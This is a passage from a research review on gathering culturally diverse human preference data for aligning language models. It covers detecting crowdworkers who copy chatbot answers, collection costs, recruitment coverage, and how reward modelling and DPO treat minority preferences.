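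Meeting contributors in person is the surest protection against AI-written answers. One researcher in the survey now prefers a small in-house group and checks its answers at random. Te Hiku Media's elders came to the radio station to record, and most respondents to the values surveys behind PLURAL spoke to an interviewer. Recording a live conversation gives similar protection when contributors are remote. Asking people to record themselves alone doesn't, because they can read a chatbot's answer aloud. In-person sessions can still distort data about values if people give a respected elder or an official-looking interviewer the answer they think is proper.

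### Comparing contributors' answers with an AI's

When a contributor only picks answer A or B, there is no writing to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) proposes a statistical test for such cases. It gives higher scores to contributors who agree with one another in ways that an AI's answers can't explain. The organiser doesn't need to know the right answers, so the test suits questions about values, which may not have right answers.

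Suppose an organiser has 200 questions, each asking which of two replies is more polite. The scoring works as follows.

1. The organiser gives the questions to a chatbot and sorts them by its answers. Say it picks A on 100 questions and B on the other 100.
2. Within each group, the organiser checks how often two contributors agree on the same question. Meera and Ravi judge for themselves. In each group, each of them sides with the chatbot 60 times and against it 40 times, and they agree with each other on 80 of the 100 questions.
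3. The organiser then works out how often Meera's answer to one question matches Ravi's answer to a different question in the same group. This is the agreement to expect if neither had read the questions. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.
4. Subtracting gives 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. The result is the same in both groups, so Meera's score with Ravi is 0.28.

Now suppose Arjun copies the chatbot every time. In the first group he always answers A, and he agrees with Ravi on 60% of the questions. Because his answer never changes, he also matches 60% of Ravi's answers to other questions in that group, so his score is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

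In general, a contributor's score is

$$s = \sum_k P(Z=k)\,(A_k - D_k)$$

where $Z$ is the chatbot's answer and $P(Z=k)$ is the share of questions on which it answered $k$. Among those questions, $A_k$ is how often the contributor agrees with a randomly chosen peer on the same question, and $D_k$ is how often their answers match across different questions. If there are more than two possible answers, the method first learns from the data which pairs of answers to count as agreement. For instance, "much better" and "slightly better" may go together often enough to count.

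Sorting by the chatbot's answers is essential. The table shows what happens in the example with and without it.

| Pair of contributors | Agreement on the same question | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge for themselves | 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| One judges, one copies the chatbot | 60% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Without sorting, two people who copied the same chatbot would look like the best contributors in the project.

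Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing human judgments. In one dataset, crowdworkers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, workers on Prolific had compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some of these workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label.

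When the simulated cheaters copied GPT-4's answers, the method ranked a real worker above a cheater 85% of the time on the preference data, compared with 70% for the same calculation without the chatbot's answers. The improvement was much smaller on the social media comments, from 92% to 94% for offensiveness and from 84% to 85% for hatefulness. The method is therefore most useful for preference data, which also has no text to check. It isn't accurate enough to justify refusing to pay someone, since some real workers scored below the average cheater.

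Unlike the chatbot in the example, real chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so two people who use the same model will still share some answers that the organiser's own run doesn't predict. On the preference data, two runs of GPT-4 agreed with each other slightly more than two people did, even after this correction. A copier still stood out when compared with honest workers, but a project in which most people copied GPT-4 might reward them for it. The organiser may also not know which model people use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping the lowest.

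The method has more serious problems when the subject is values. If Arjun had read every question carefully and honestly shared the chatbot's opinion each time, his score would still be 0. Someone from a religious minority might score just as badly if their judgments of politeness were mostly unrelated to Ravi's. The method treats contributors as interchangeable, so an organiser who removed everyone with a low score might remove the people the project set out to include. Comparing people only within their own group would help, but only if each group had enough members.

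The test also needs several people to answer the same questions, so it could work on the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged, but it would be nearly useless for PRISM.

Zhang and colleagues' method works best against people who, on any given question, either judge for themselves or don't try. It protects much less against someone who forms an opinion, looks at the chatbot's and then changes their mind. Zhang and colleagues reasonably consider such elaborate mixing unrealistic for lazy workers, but honest contributors who use AI for a second opinion may behave similarly. The experiments also used simulated cheaters and models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

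For written answers, Zhang and colleagues suggest a rougher version. A model scores each text on a list of features, which for a review of a scientific paper might include how critical it is of the data. The organiser scores a chatbot's text in the same way, removes whatever the human texts share with it, and compares what remains. Advice about a family quarrel could be scored on how much deference it recommends. The mathematical guarantees don't cover this version. It also relies on an AI to judge what makes each person's answer distinctive, which is risky for a community the AI understands badly.

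### Languages that AI writes badly

Contributors have little reason to use a chatbot that writes their language badly, because correcting its answer can take longer than writing their own. For this reason, one researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey thought AI use was still not such a big problem in underrepresented languages.

Another respondent thought the opposite, that machine-generated text in these languages is easier to submit and harder to detect. Both may be right about different projects. Bad AI writing won't tempt a volunteer who cares about the language, and other speakers will notice it quickly. But someone who only wants to be paid may submit it if the organiser can't read the language and has nobody to check. The dataset then gets text that is artificial and wrong. The survey doesn't report rates by language, so it doesn't show which situation is more common.

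The protection will probably weaken as models improve. Using a chatbot becomes tempting once fixing its Malagasy answer takes less time than writing one from scratch. Models' grammar may also improve before their local knowledge does. The Indian models whose answers leaned toward American opinion show that a model can work in a language without reflecting its speakers' views. A contributor could then submit a fluent Malagasy answer based on another country's manners, and a reviewer who checked only the language would accept it.

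This is a reason to collect text in small languages soon, though there is little direct evidence on how fast contributors' habits are changing. A project could measure this by repeating the same task each year with people it knows, some in a supervised room and others at home, and comparing the answers.

### Help that lets people take part

A complete ban on AI would also exclude some people. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers whether crowdworkers' use of AI could ever be acceptable. Of the 120 who gave a usable answer, only 14 said never, and 22 accepted AI for editing or correcting grammar. Six mentioned people who would otherwise struggle, such as non-native speakers or people with dyslexia.

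In scientific publishing, *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the pattern its title describes. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that biomedical papers written with AI help had a larger share of first authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries, and a somewhat larger share from poorer countries. These findings suggest that the tools meet a real need, though they don't prove that AI got anyone published who otherwise wouldn't have been.

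Journal papers are meant to be in standard scientific English, so smoothing out an author's style does no harm there. The same help can ruin a contribution to a commissioned community dataset, which is meant to preserve what is distinctive about the way people write. The people running such a project therefore have to consider separately what each tool does.

Dictation is the easiest use of AI to defend. Someone who speaks Bambara but never learned to write it could answer aloud and let software transcribe the recording. The software will make mistakes, but another speaker can correct them by listening, and the opinions remain the contributor's own. Some contributors' transcripts may need more correction than others. Te Hiku Media's recogniser, for example, makes more mistakes when speakers mix Māori and English.

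Translation can also widen access. If Meta had translated Community Alignment's English instructions, it would have removed one obstacle for many Indians without changing their answers. Translating what contributors write is riskier, because the translation may make them sound more or less polite than they intended. For example, a Yoruba speaker writing in English uses "you" for both a friend and an elder, so a program translating the text into Yoruba may wrongly use or omit the respectful pronoun.

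Editing with AI is the hardest case because it feels harmless. Velutharambath and colleagues cite *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) for the finding that even light AI editing can change a text's meaning and voice. For example, a model tidying a text may delete an apology that the contributor repeated out of respect.

A sensible rule would be to let people use AI only after they have recorded or written their own answer, and to keep the original with the edited version. Developers could then train on the originals when they want a model to learn a community's manners, and on the edited versions when they only need clear sentences. Velutharambath and colleagues also recommend asking contributors which tool they used and for what.

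Paired texts would also let researchers measure what the AI help changed. *A Multi-Dialectal, Longitudinal Corpus of Human-AI Hybrid Language Production*, by Gan, Dunn and colleagues, describes such a collection from 693 speakers of five national varieties of English, who wrote with and without AI over four weeks. The AI help ranged from suggestions about style to writing part of an essay. A similar collection in Hausa or Malagasy would give projects in those languages better evidence for deciding what AI help to allow.

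## Cost and scale compared

Meeting contributors in person is the surest way to keep chatbots out of their answers, but it costs far more than posting a task online. The difference is hard to quantify because few projects publish a full budget. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed pay rates, for about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. This collection appears to be the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, since Maseno University's *The African Next Voices Workshop* describes a one-year pilot in the same five languages.

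| Project | People | Coverage | Output | Time | Funding or pay | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's 2018 campaign | Over 2,500 | 1 language | Over 300 hours of read speech | 10 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| MasakhaNER | 2 to 6 per language | 10 languages | About 26,700 labelled sentences | Unknown | No pay; other costs unknown | Unknown |
| Aya Dataset | 2,997 registered | 65 languages | 204,114 prompt-answer pairs | Began January 2023, published 2024 | No pay; other costs unknown | Unknown |
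| PRISM | 1,500 | 38 countries of residence, almost all in English | 68,371 rated answers | 1 month | £9 an hour, about £14,850 in total | 22p per rated answer, pay only |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 countries, 5 languages | 233,319 comparisons | Two rounds in 2025 | $28 to $90 an hour; total unknown | Unknown |
| African Next Voices | Unknown | 3 countries, 18 languages | 9,000 hours of speech | About 2 years | At least $2.2 million | At least $244 an hour |
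| AfriVoices-KE | 4,677 | 5 languages | 3,005 hours of speech | Planned for 1 year | $16 per usable hour to speakers; total unknown | Unknown |
| WAXAL | Unknown | 21 languages | Over 11,000 hours of speech | 3 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| PLURAL | No new contributors | 20 countries | About 500,000 synthetic pairs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Volunteers' unpaid time also has a monetary value. Aya's volunteers wrote 138,844 pairs from scratch. If each pair took five minutes, the writing took about 11,600 hours. It would have cost roughly 350,000 Canadian dollars at the 30 Canadian dollars an hour that Cohere paid its professional correctors.

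### PRISM in 92 countries

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 a person. If everyone had finished, the pay would have been

$$1{,}500 \times \frac{70}{60} \times \text{£}9 = \text{£}15{,}750$$

The actual total was slightly lower.

The values surveys behind PLURAL covered 92 countries and territories, and 1,200 people is a common size for a national opinion survey. Paying that many people in each country to do PRISM's task would cost

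$$92 \times 1{,}200 \times \text{£}10.50 = \text{£}1{,}159{,}200$$

That is £12,600 per country. If people worked at the same pace as PRISM's contributors, they would rate about 5 million answers. At Community Alignment's rates of $28 to $90 an hour, the same work would cost $3.6 million to $11.6 million.

A sample of 1,200 is large enough for most questions about a whole country. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one answer, a random sample of $n$ people will estimate that share with a 95% margin of error of

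$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,200 people, the margin of error is at most 2.8 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many people and four times the pay. But this calculation holds only if everyone judges the same question, and nearly all of PRISM's contributors asked their own. A national version would need some shared prompts, as Community Alignment has.

### What contributors' pay leaves out

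The £1.16 million would cover only contributors' pay. Prolific charges researchers a fee on top of that. It also has few or no eligible workers in many countries, as PRISM found in Africa. In those countries, a project would have to hire local recruiters, translate its instructions and find people to check answers in each language.

The Kenyan speakers earned 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of recordings that passed review. Transcribers earned $38 an hour and transcript reviewers $27, but Wanzare and colleagues don't specify whether these two rates are per hour of audio or per hour of work. If they are per hour of audio, an hour of transcribed and reviewed speech cost $81, about five times the speaker's share. If they are per hour of work, it cost more, because transcribing an hour of speech takes several hours.

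Having people read aloud removes the need for transcripts, but someone has to supply the text. In the team's pilot trials, an hour of usable read speech required 800 to 1,000 sentences. Translators and writers earned 10 shillings a sentence, so a completely new script for that hour would cost at least four times what the reader earned. The team saved money by also collecting sentences from existing texts.

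Finding speakers was expensive as well. Local organisers could claim 3,000 to 5,000 shillings for a day's venue hire and the same for a night's accommodation, so one overnight trip might cost as much as three to five hours of recordings. Each language then needed 25 to 55 reviewers to accept or reject recordings, and another 5 to 10 people to audit the reviewers' decisions. The team also built its own app because existing ones were too hard to adapt. It kept crashing at first and didn't work reliably on older budget phones.

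The only published funding figure for all of African Next Voices is the Gates Foundation's $2.2 million, which Africanews (2025) credits with making the project possible. Divided by 9,000 hours, that is $244 an hour, or about 15 times what a Kenyan speaker earned. The true cost is higher because Meta also contributed, but Marivate and colleagues don't give the amount. According to *Omnilingual ASR*, the project ultimately aims for tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 languages. At $244 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost nearly $5 million.

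If overheads were as large for a 92-country PRISM, it would cost nearly £18 million instead of £1.16 million. That estimate is probably too high, since ratings need no transcription and one website can serve many countries. Still, a budget based on pay alone would be much too low, most of all where recruiters have to travel to find people.

### What AI companies pay for human data

These sums are small for the AI industry. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, up from $1 billion the year before. Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks for AI models and grade the results, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

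Mercor earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. These companies therefore paid a single supplier about $3 million a day. The Gates Foundation's grant for African Next Voices would have covered less than one day of that spending, and even the £18 million version of PRISM would have covered only about a week.

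Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, whereas a Kenyan speaker's pay was about 7% of the average cost of an hour of speech in African Next Voices. One reason may be that Mercor's contractors are much better paid. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. Recruiting a herder in Maasai country may cost more in travel than in pay, and raising the pay would add little to the total cost.

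Estimates for the whole industry are less certain. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on simulated environments where models practise tasks, rising to $8 billion in 2030. *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion in a year for all AI companies, with about five of them spending most of it. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that leading developers probably spend more on human data than on training compute.

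Most of this money buys expertise in fields such as programming, finance and law, where a better model can bring in more customers. A model that can greet a Luo elder properly will earn its developer very little. Large AI companies could easily afford a project like PRISM in every country, but they have little commercial reason to pay for one, so foundations fund much of the African work. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of just under $5 million over 40 months for models and tools in African languages. The Gates Foundation's *Mozilla Foundation* (2020) lists an earlier grant to Mozilla of $3.3 million over 52 months for African voice technology.

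### What more money can't fix

When few people write a language, a developer can't quickly get more writers by spending more. *Building African Voices* (2022) describes making synthetic voices for Luo and Suba, both spoken in Kenya, by recording people reading text from websites. The researchers wanted to select good sentences, but they found so little Suba text that they had to use all of it. A developer can record speech instead, but someone who can write the language still has to transcribe it before a language model can train on it as text.

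Neither Luo nor Suba had a standard spelling, and the researchers found several versions of the same words. Inconsistent spelling makes a small dataset effectively smaller, because each version appears less often in the training data. A project can set its own standard, as Wanzare and colleagues did for each of their languages, but people who speak another dialect may then have to write in a form that feels foreign to them, which higher pay would not change.

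Contributors also leave, as many of Aya's volunteers did. Pay might keep some people for longer, but it can cause other problems. In Kenya, many participants expected cash as soon as they finished recording, and others didn't want to give the ID and phone numbers that the team needed to pay them. Wanzare and colleagues had more success when respected local people did the recruiting, and when participants could get help afterwards in WhatsApp groups. A new project can pay such recruiters, but it would rely on trust that they had spent years earning from their neighbours.

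Values data can also become outdated. General principles seem to last, judging by the PRISM contributors who returned after two years, but opinions about a war or an election may change sooner. A developer can pay for new judgments, but people will keep using models trained on the old ones until the developer retrains them.

### How much is enough

No commissioned dataset is nearly large enough for pretraining. If people speak about 8,000 words an hour, the 9,000 hours in African Next Voices contain roughly 70 million words across 18 languages. Meta trained its models on more than 400,000 times as many words. A model learns what people farm, cook, celebrate and argue about from text on that scale, and a few thousand commissioned answers can't replace it.

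Fine-tuning takes much less data than pretraining, as the gains from PRISM's ratings and MasakhaNER's labels show. The source of the data can also matter more than the amount, since MasakhaNER's Hausa labels were more useful for African languages than a much larger English dataset.

*The Culture Funnel* found that the share of cultural content drops sharply after pretraining, which helps put the size of commissioned sets in perspective. Sahu and colleagues used Cohere's Command A model to label each item by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. The types included knowledge, social dynamics, preference, bias and a general category for things like food and holidays. For example, a PRISM message from a British person who hated the vote for Brexit counted as a cultural preference.

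These labels are rough. Three people checked a sample of items in six languages, including Chinese in both simplified and traditional scripts. Their agreement about culture ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with the majority of the checkers was similar in most languages, but only 0.11 for traditional Chinese. Sahu and colleagues argue that people disagree because culture is hard to define. That is fair, but it also means we can learn little from small differences between datasets.

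The drop from the web sample to the reasoning set is too large to come from labelling errors alone. The trend across the stages in between is less clear. Sahu and colleagues describe a decline at every stage, but by their figures the preference set was more cultural than the instruction set.

Subject matter explains much of the overall decline. Mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction set and 89% of the reasoning set, and a maths problem rarely depends on local customs. But the cultural share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% in the web sample, 49% in the instruction set, 36% in the preference set and 26% in the reasoning set.

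Commissioned sets look much larger if we count only cultural items. Sahu and colleagues labelled 1.5 million prompts from the instruction set, of which about 182,000 are cultural. Aya's volunteers wrote about 91,000 cultural prompts, half as many, in a set one-eleventh the size. PRISM has about 4,000 cultural conversations, compared with 11,000 cultural prompts in a preference set nearly eight times as large.

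A few thousand contributors can therefore make a real difference to the training mix, as long as developers don't outweigh their work with other data. Cohere largely did this with the Aya model, giving the volunteers' pairs a tenth of the mix. The count also doesn't measure accuracy. In every dataset, most cultural items concerned facts, food or holidays, so the totals overstate how much data there is on preferences and manners.

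Sahu and colleagues also tested whether training on more cultural material improves a model. They translated 50,000 prompts from the English instruction set into 66 languages, kept the 475,000 items labeled as cultural, and trained TinyAya further on those. Accuracy on NormAd's etiquette questions rose by only 0.2 points, from 70.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 points on mathematics.

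The translated data had more than twice as many items as the whole Aya Dataset, but it achieved almost nothing. Since the prompts were first written in English, translating them may have added languages without adding much local knowledge. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with data that people had chosen or written specifically for its cultural content. They didn't train on such data, so we can't tell from their experiment how much better it would have done.

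Their other experiment used the full, unfiltered translated set. They trained one model on the plain text and another on the same text with labels attached, so the second model could learn, for example, that a question concerned social customs in India. They removed about half of the labels at random so that the model wouldn't depend on them. The labelled version scored 73.4% on NormAd, against 65.4% for the plain one. It also scored 6 points higher on a test of social bias, about the same in mathematics, and 1 point lower on everyday cultural knowledge.

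This result is encouraging for small projects because labels cost much less than new text. Aya and PRISM asked contributors where they came from, and a new project could easily also ask its contributors which region or custom each answer concerns. Their labels would also be more accurate than ones a model inferred from the text.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs. The answer probably differs between learning a few rules of etiquette and learning how a community thinks about family duty. A project can test this by training the same model on 1,000 locally written examples, then 2,000, then 4,000, and asking people from the community to compare the results without knowing which is which. If they stop noticing an improvement, further money might be better spent on different questions or different contributors.

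## Representation compared: who contributes and whose judgments count

Trying to include a minority group changes a model only if the project can reach members of that group and the training method gives their judgments some weight.

### Whom each way of recruiting misses

The main projects recruited people in four ways: inviting volunteers, hiring from an online panel, filling quotas, and sending interviewers to people's homes.

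| Method and example | People offline | Older people | People with little schooling | Speakers of minority dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (Aya Dataset) | Missed, unless a relative types for them | Few, since over two thirds of users were 18 to 35 | Missed if they can't write the language | Included only if they happen to join |
| Online panel (PRISM) | Missed | Few, even in the census-matched British group | Few, since 59% had a degree | Missed, since 99% of the text is in English |
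| Online quotas (Community Alignment) | Missed | Included, some with help by video call | Few in India | Missed, since each country had one or two standard languages |
| Face-to-face survey (source of PLURAL) | Reached | Reached | Reached, because an interviewer can read the questions aloud | Reached if the interviewer speaks a language they know well |

Quotas help less than they seem to because they balance only the traits a project counts, and only among people it can already recruit. A 70-year-old Indian who reads English and has joined an online panel counts toward the quota for older people, but may have little in common with a neighbor of the same age who has never used a computer. Education is the hardest trait to balance because the task requires reading long answers on a screen.

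Face-to-face surveys represent all four groups best, but interviewers have mostly asked general questions rather than collected judgments of chatbot answers. An interviewer could also read two candidate responses aloud in the local dialect and note which one the person prefers and why. Because such interviews are expensive, they make most sense for data about values, where it matters who is answering. For recipes or the names of festivals, a few keen volunteers may do just as well.

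### Counting contributors by their share

The number of people who took part can be misleading if a few of them did most of the work. A better measure is the effective number of contributors,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the data that person $i$ produced. If everyone contributes equally, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is simply the number of people. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament where one or two hold most of the seats.

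The median language in the Aya Dataset had 15 contributors. Suppose that one of the 15 writes 60% of the text and the other 14 split the rest equally, at about 2.9% each. The squared shares add up to 0.371, so the effective number of contributors is about 2.7. Recruiting more people to share the remaining 40% could raise it to at most $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8. For the Aya languages in which a single volunteer wrote all the text, the effective number is 1.

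A developer can raise the effective number by discarding some of the dominant person's text. In the example, keeping a sixth of that text would raise the number to 11.7 but halve the dataset, a serious loss for a language with only a few hundred pairs. Limiting how much each person may submit avoids discarding text that has already been written, but it may turn away the only person willing to do the work.

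### Absent voices and divided communities

Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose 20% of a population is over 60, but only five of a project's 100 contributors are. Counting each of the five four times, and everyone else slightly less than once, corrects the proportions. The formula above also works for weights, and gives an effective sample of 68 people instead of 100.

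The larger problem is that, even after weighting, the views of everyone over 60 still come from five people, all of them online. Weighting assumes that these five resemble the people who are missing. It cannot represent a group with no contributors. PRISM had nobody living in India, so a developer cannot learn what people there would have chosen by reweighting its other contributors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about later stages, where adjusting a model's probabilities only moves them among the answers already represented.

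Including someone from a community is not enough if its members disagree. Suppose 60% of a community think a daughter should follow her father's wishes about marriage and 40% don't. A contributor picked at random will hold the minority view 40% of the time, and the dataset will contain only one view in either case. With three contributors, as in seven of AfriHate's languages, a majority vote would favor the minority view 35% of the time, and with 15 it would do so 21% of the time.

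A question therefore needs more contributors when people disagree about it. Almost any adult who grew up with the custom can explain why Emily shouldn't pass the salt with her left hand, but a project asking about marriage needs enough people to show how opinions differ.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that the choice of judges can matter even for ordinary chatbot answers. In its dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked the six models in the same order. With ten models, the same disturbance from changing the judges would alter the ranking with a probability of 0.86. Preference training also uses the individual items rather than the ranking, so models trained on the two pools' choices could learn different things.

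Adding countries to a dataset doesn't ensure that it represents disagreement within each one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a dataset may be "globally broad yet internally majority-focused", and cites an earlier review that classified 97.1% of 105 cultural alignment benchmarks as majority-focused. Benchmarks are tests rather than training sets, but a developer who relies on majority-focused ones will not notice that a model fails minorities.

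A model can predict a national average correctly while being wrong about every group in the country. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer answer A. A model that swaps the two percentages will still correctly predict that half the country prefers A.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose now that a project has recruited well, and its contributors include a minority in the right proportion. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and assume that a single set of scores explains them. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score, or reward, $r$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

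$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Let a share $m$ of contributors always prefer B, while everyone else always prefers A. Training looks for the gap between the two rewards that best fits the pooled choices. The best fit is the gap at which the predicted probability of preferring A equals the share who chose it, $1-m$. Solving for the gap gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{1-m}{m}$$

If 5% of contributors prefer B, the reward gap between A and B is 2.94. Recruiting more of them, until they make up 20%, shrinks the gap to 1.39, but A is still ahead. B overtakes A only when its supporters become the majority. The training data contained two consistent groups, but the reward model fits an average person who slightly favors A. *PEBS* (2026) points out that such an average needn't match any individual contributor.

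The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. If training runs to its optimum, the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. DPO has the same optimum, as in the earlier example with secular and religious replies. The table assumes that the starting model was equally likely to give either answer.

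| Share preferring B | Learned reward gap | B's chance when β = 1 | B's chance when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 5% | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| 20% | 1.39 | 20% | about 1 in a million |
| 40% | 0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 45% | 12% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the chatbot reproduces the contributors' proportions. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common default for DPO, a project could spend most of its budget on finding enough minority contributors to raise their share from 5% to 20%, and users would notice no difference in the chatbot.

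Real chatbots won't match these figures exactly, because people are less consistent than the two groups in the example and a chatbot can give far more than two answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

Xiao and colleagues also show that setting $\beta$ to 1 is not enough, because the result depends on the model the chatbot started from. They generated pairs of answers from Llama 2 and an older Meta model, and found that the starting model often gave nearly all of the probability to one answer in the pair, perhaps because longer answers are less likely to be produced word for word.

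This creates a dilemma for a community whose views the starting model rarely expresses. Suppose B is the community's usual advice, 80% of its members prefer it to A, and the starting model gives it 1% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained chatbot gives B only about 4% of the time. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the chatbot give B rather than A by more than 10,000 to 1, so the majority gets its answer but the other 20% almost never get theirs.

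Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the chatbot's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. Their first version sometimes produced nonsense, including an answer that only repeated the word "thank", so they applied the reward only to answers that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for the older model.

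The restriction is unfortunate for underrepresented communities, since the starting model may assign their answers low probability. It is also unclear that users want proportional answers, which suit a model that predicts survey results better than one that helps a person write to their mother. Someone in the 20% would get advice they agree with one time in five, and everyone else would get advice they disagree with just as often.

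### Separate models for groups

The simplest way to avoid pooling two groups is to train a model for each. The PLURAL team did this for countries, and *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also adapts preferences to a specified country. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* trains on the preferences of particular social groups. In the example above, people who prefer B would get a model that gives B, even if there are few of them.

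That works as long as the members of each group agree. If 70% of a group prefer B, a model trained only on that group with $\beta$ at 0.1 will give A about once in 4,800 answers. The 30% who prefer A may then be worse off than before if the general model gave A. Dividing the group further helps only until the subgroups are too small to give reliable estimates. PRISM has 31 Muslim contributors, and even if they were a random sample, a percentage based on 31 people could be off by up to 18 points either way.

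Stereotyping is a more serious objection. A model that receives only the label "Muslim" or "over 65" may exaggerate its associations with that label. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is amplifying a stereotype. A test that checks only whether answers change with the label would give exaggerated answers a good score.

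Someone also has to decide which model a user gets. If the company infers a person's religion from their name or their messages, it will sometimes be wrong, and many people would object even when it is right. Letting users choose is better, though a Zulu speaker who wants help with a spreadsheet shouldn't have to pick a set of values first.

### Personal models

A personal model avoids group labels by learning from each user's own choices. In PRISM-X, this was only slightly better than pooling everyone's ratings. *PEBS* cites a benchmark of individual preferences on which the best reward models were right 75.9% of the time.

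*PEBS* models each rater separately, partly because people use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 85. Its title refers to "shrinkage", a statistical technique that pulls an estimate toward the average when there is little data. This is sensible for noisy ratings, but a new user gets the average person's model at first, and someone with unusual views waits longest for a good one.

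Personal models also suit some values better than others. They are less suited to politeness, which involves the person being addressed as well as the user. A community's manners are partly shared rules that no individual's ratings fully capture. If a Yoruba teenager keeps choosing answers without the respectful pronoun, a personal model will learn to leave it out, even in a message to the teenager's grandmother.

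Success with individuals does not show that a system represents a population. A company might predict frequent users' tastes very well but serve people who rarely use its product badly, and these are likely to be the same people that online recruitment missed.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who wants a single model for everyone can change how training combines people's interests. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to preference training, using a rule from social choice theory that rates an outcome by how well it serves whoever it serves worst.

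To measure the effect of pooling, the researchers first used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes, then trained a single reward model on both groups' choices.

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

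Even when the larger group outnumbered the smaller by only two to one, the reward model was right less often for the smaller group than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Raising the smaller group's share from one user in 11 to one in three improved accuracy for that group by less than 7 points. This fits the calculation above, in which increasing the minority's share narrows the gap but the minority still loses.

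The method has two stages. The first starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each model on the users assigned to it and repeats the process until the groups settle. The second stage identifies the group the chatbot currently serves worst, adjusts the chatbot to please that group, and checks again.

In the experiments, the sorting placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. On one set of tastes, a chatbot trained on pooled data, with a 10 to 1 ratio of larger-group to smaller-group data, won only 45% of comparisons with the original model when GPT-4 judged by the smaller group's taste. The chatbot trained with the new method won 60%. It also did slightly better by the larger group's taste, winning 57.5% of comparisons, while the chatbot trained on pooled data won 55%.

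The groups were artificial, the test had only 50 prompts, and some of the preferences were easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text, but a review can be both. A single reply can't satisfy both grieving users who want it to center on prayer and those who want religion left out.

When two groups want opposite things and lose equally from the wrong answer, the rule leads the chatbot to give each answer half the time. A group with 5% of the population then has as much influence as one with 95%. Its influence depends on whether the developer counts it as a group, not on how many of its members are recruited. Splitting one group into two, or merging two into one, can change the outcome even if nobody's preferences change.

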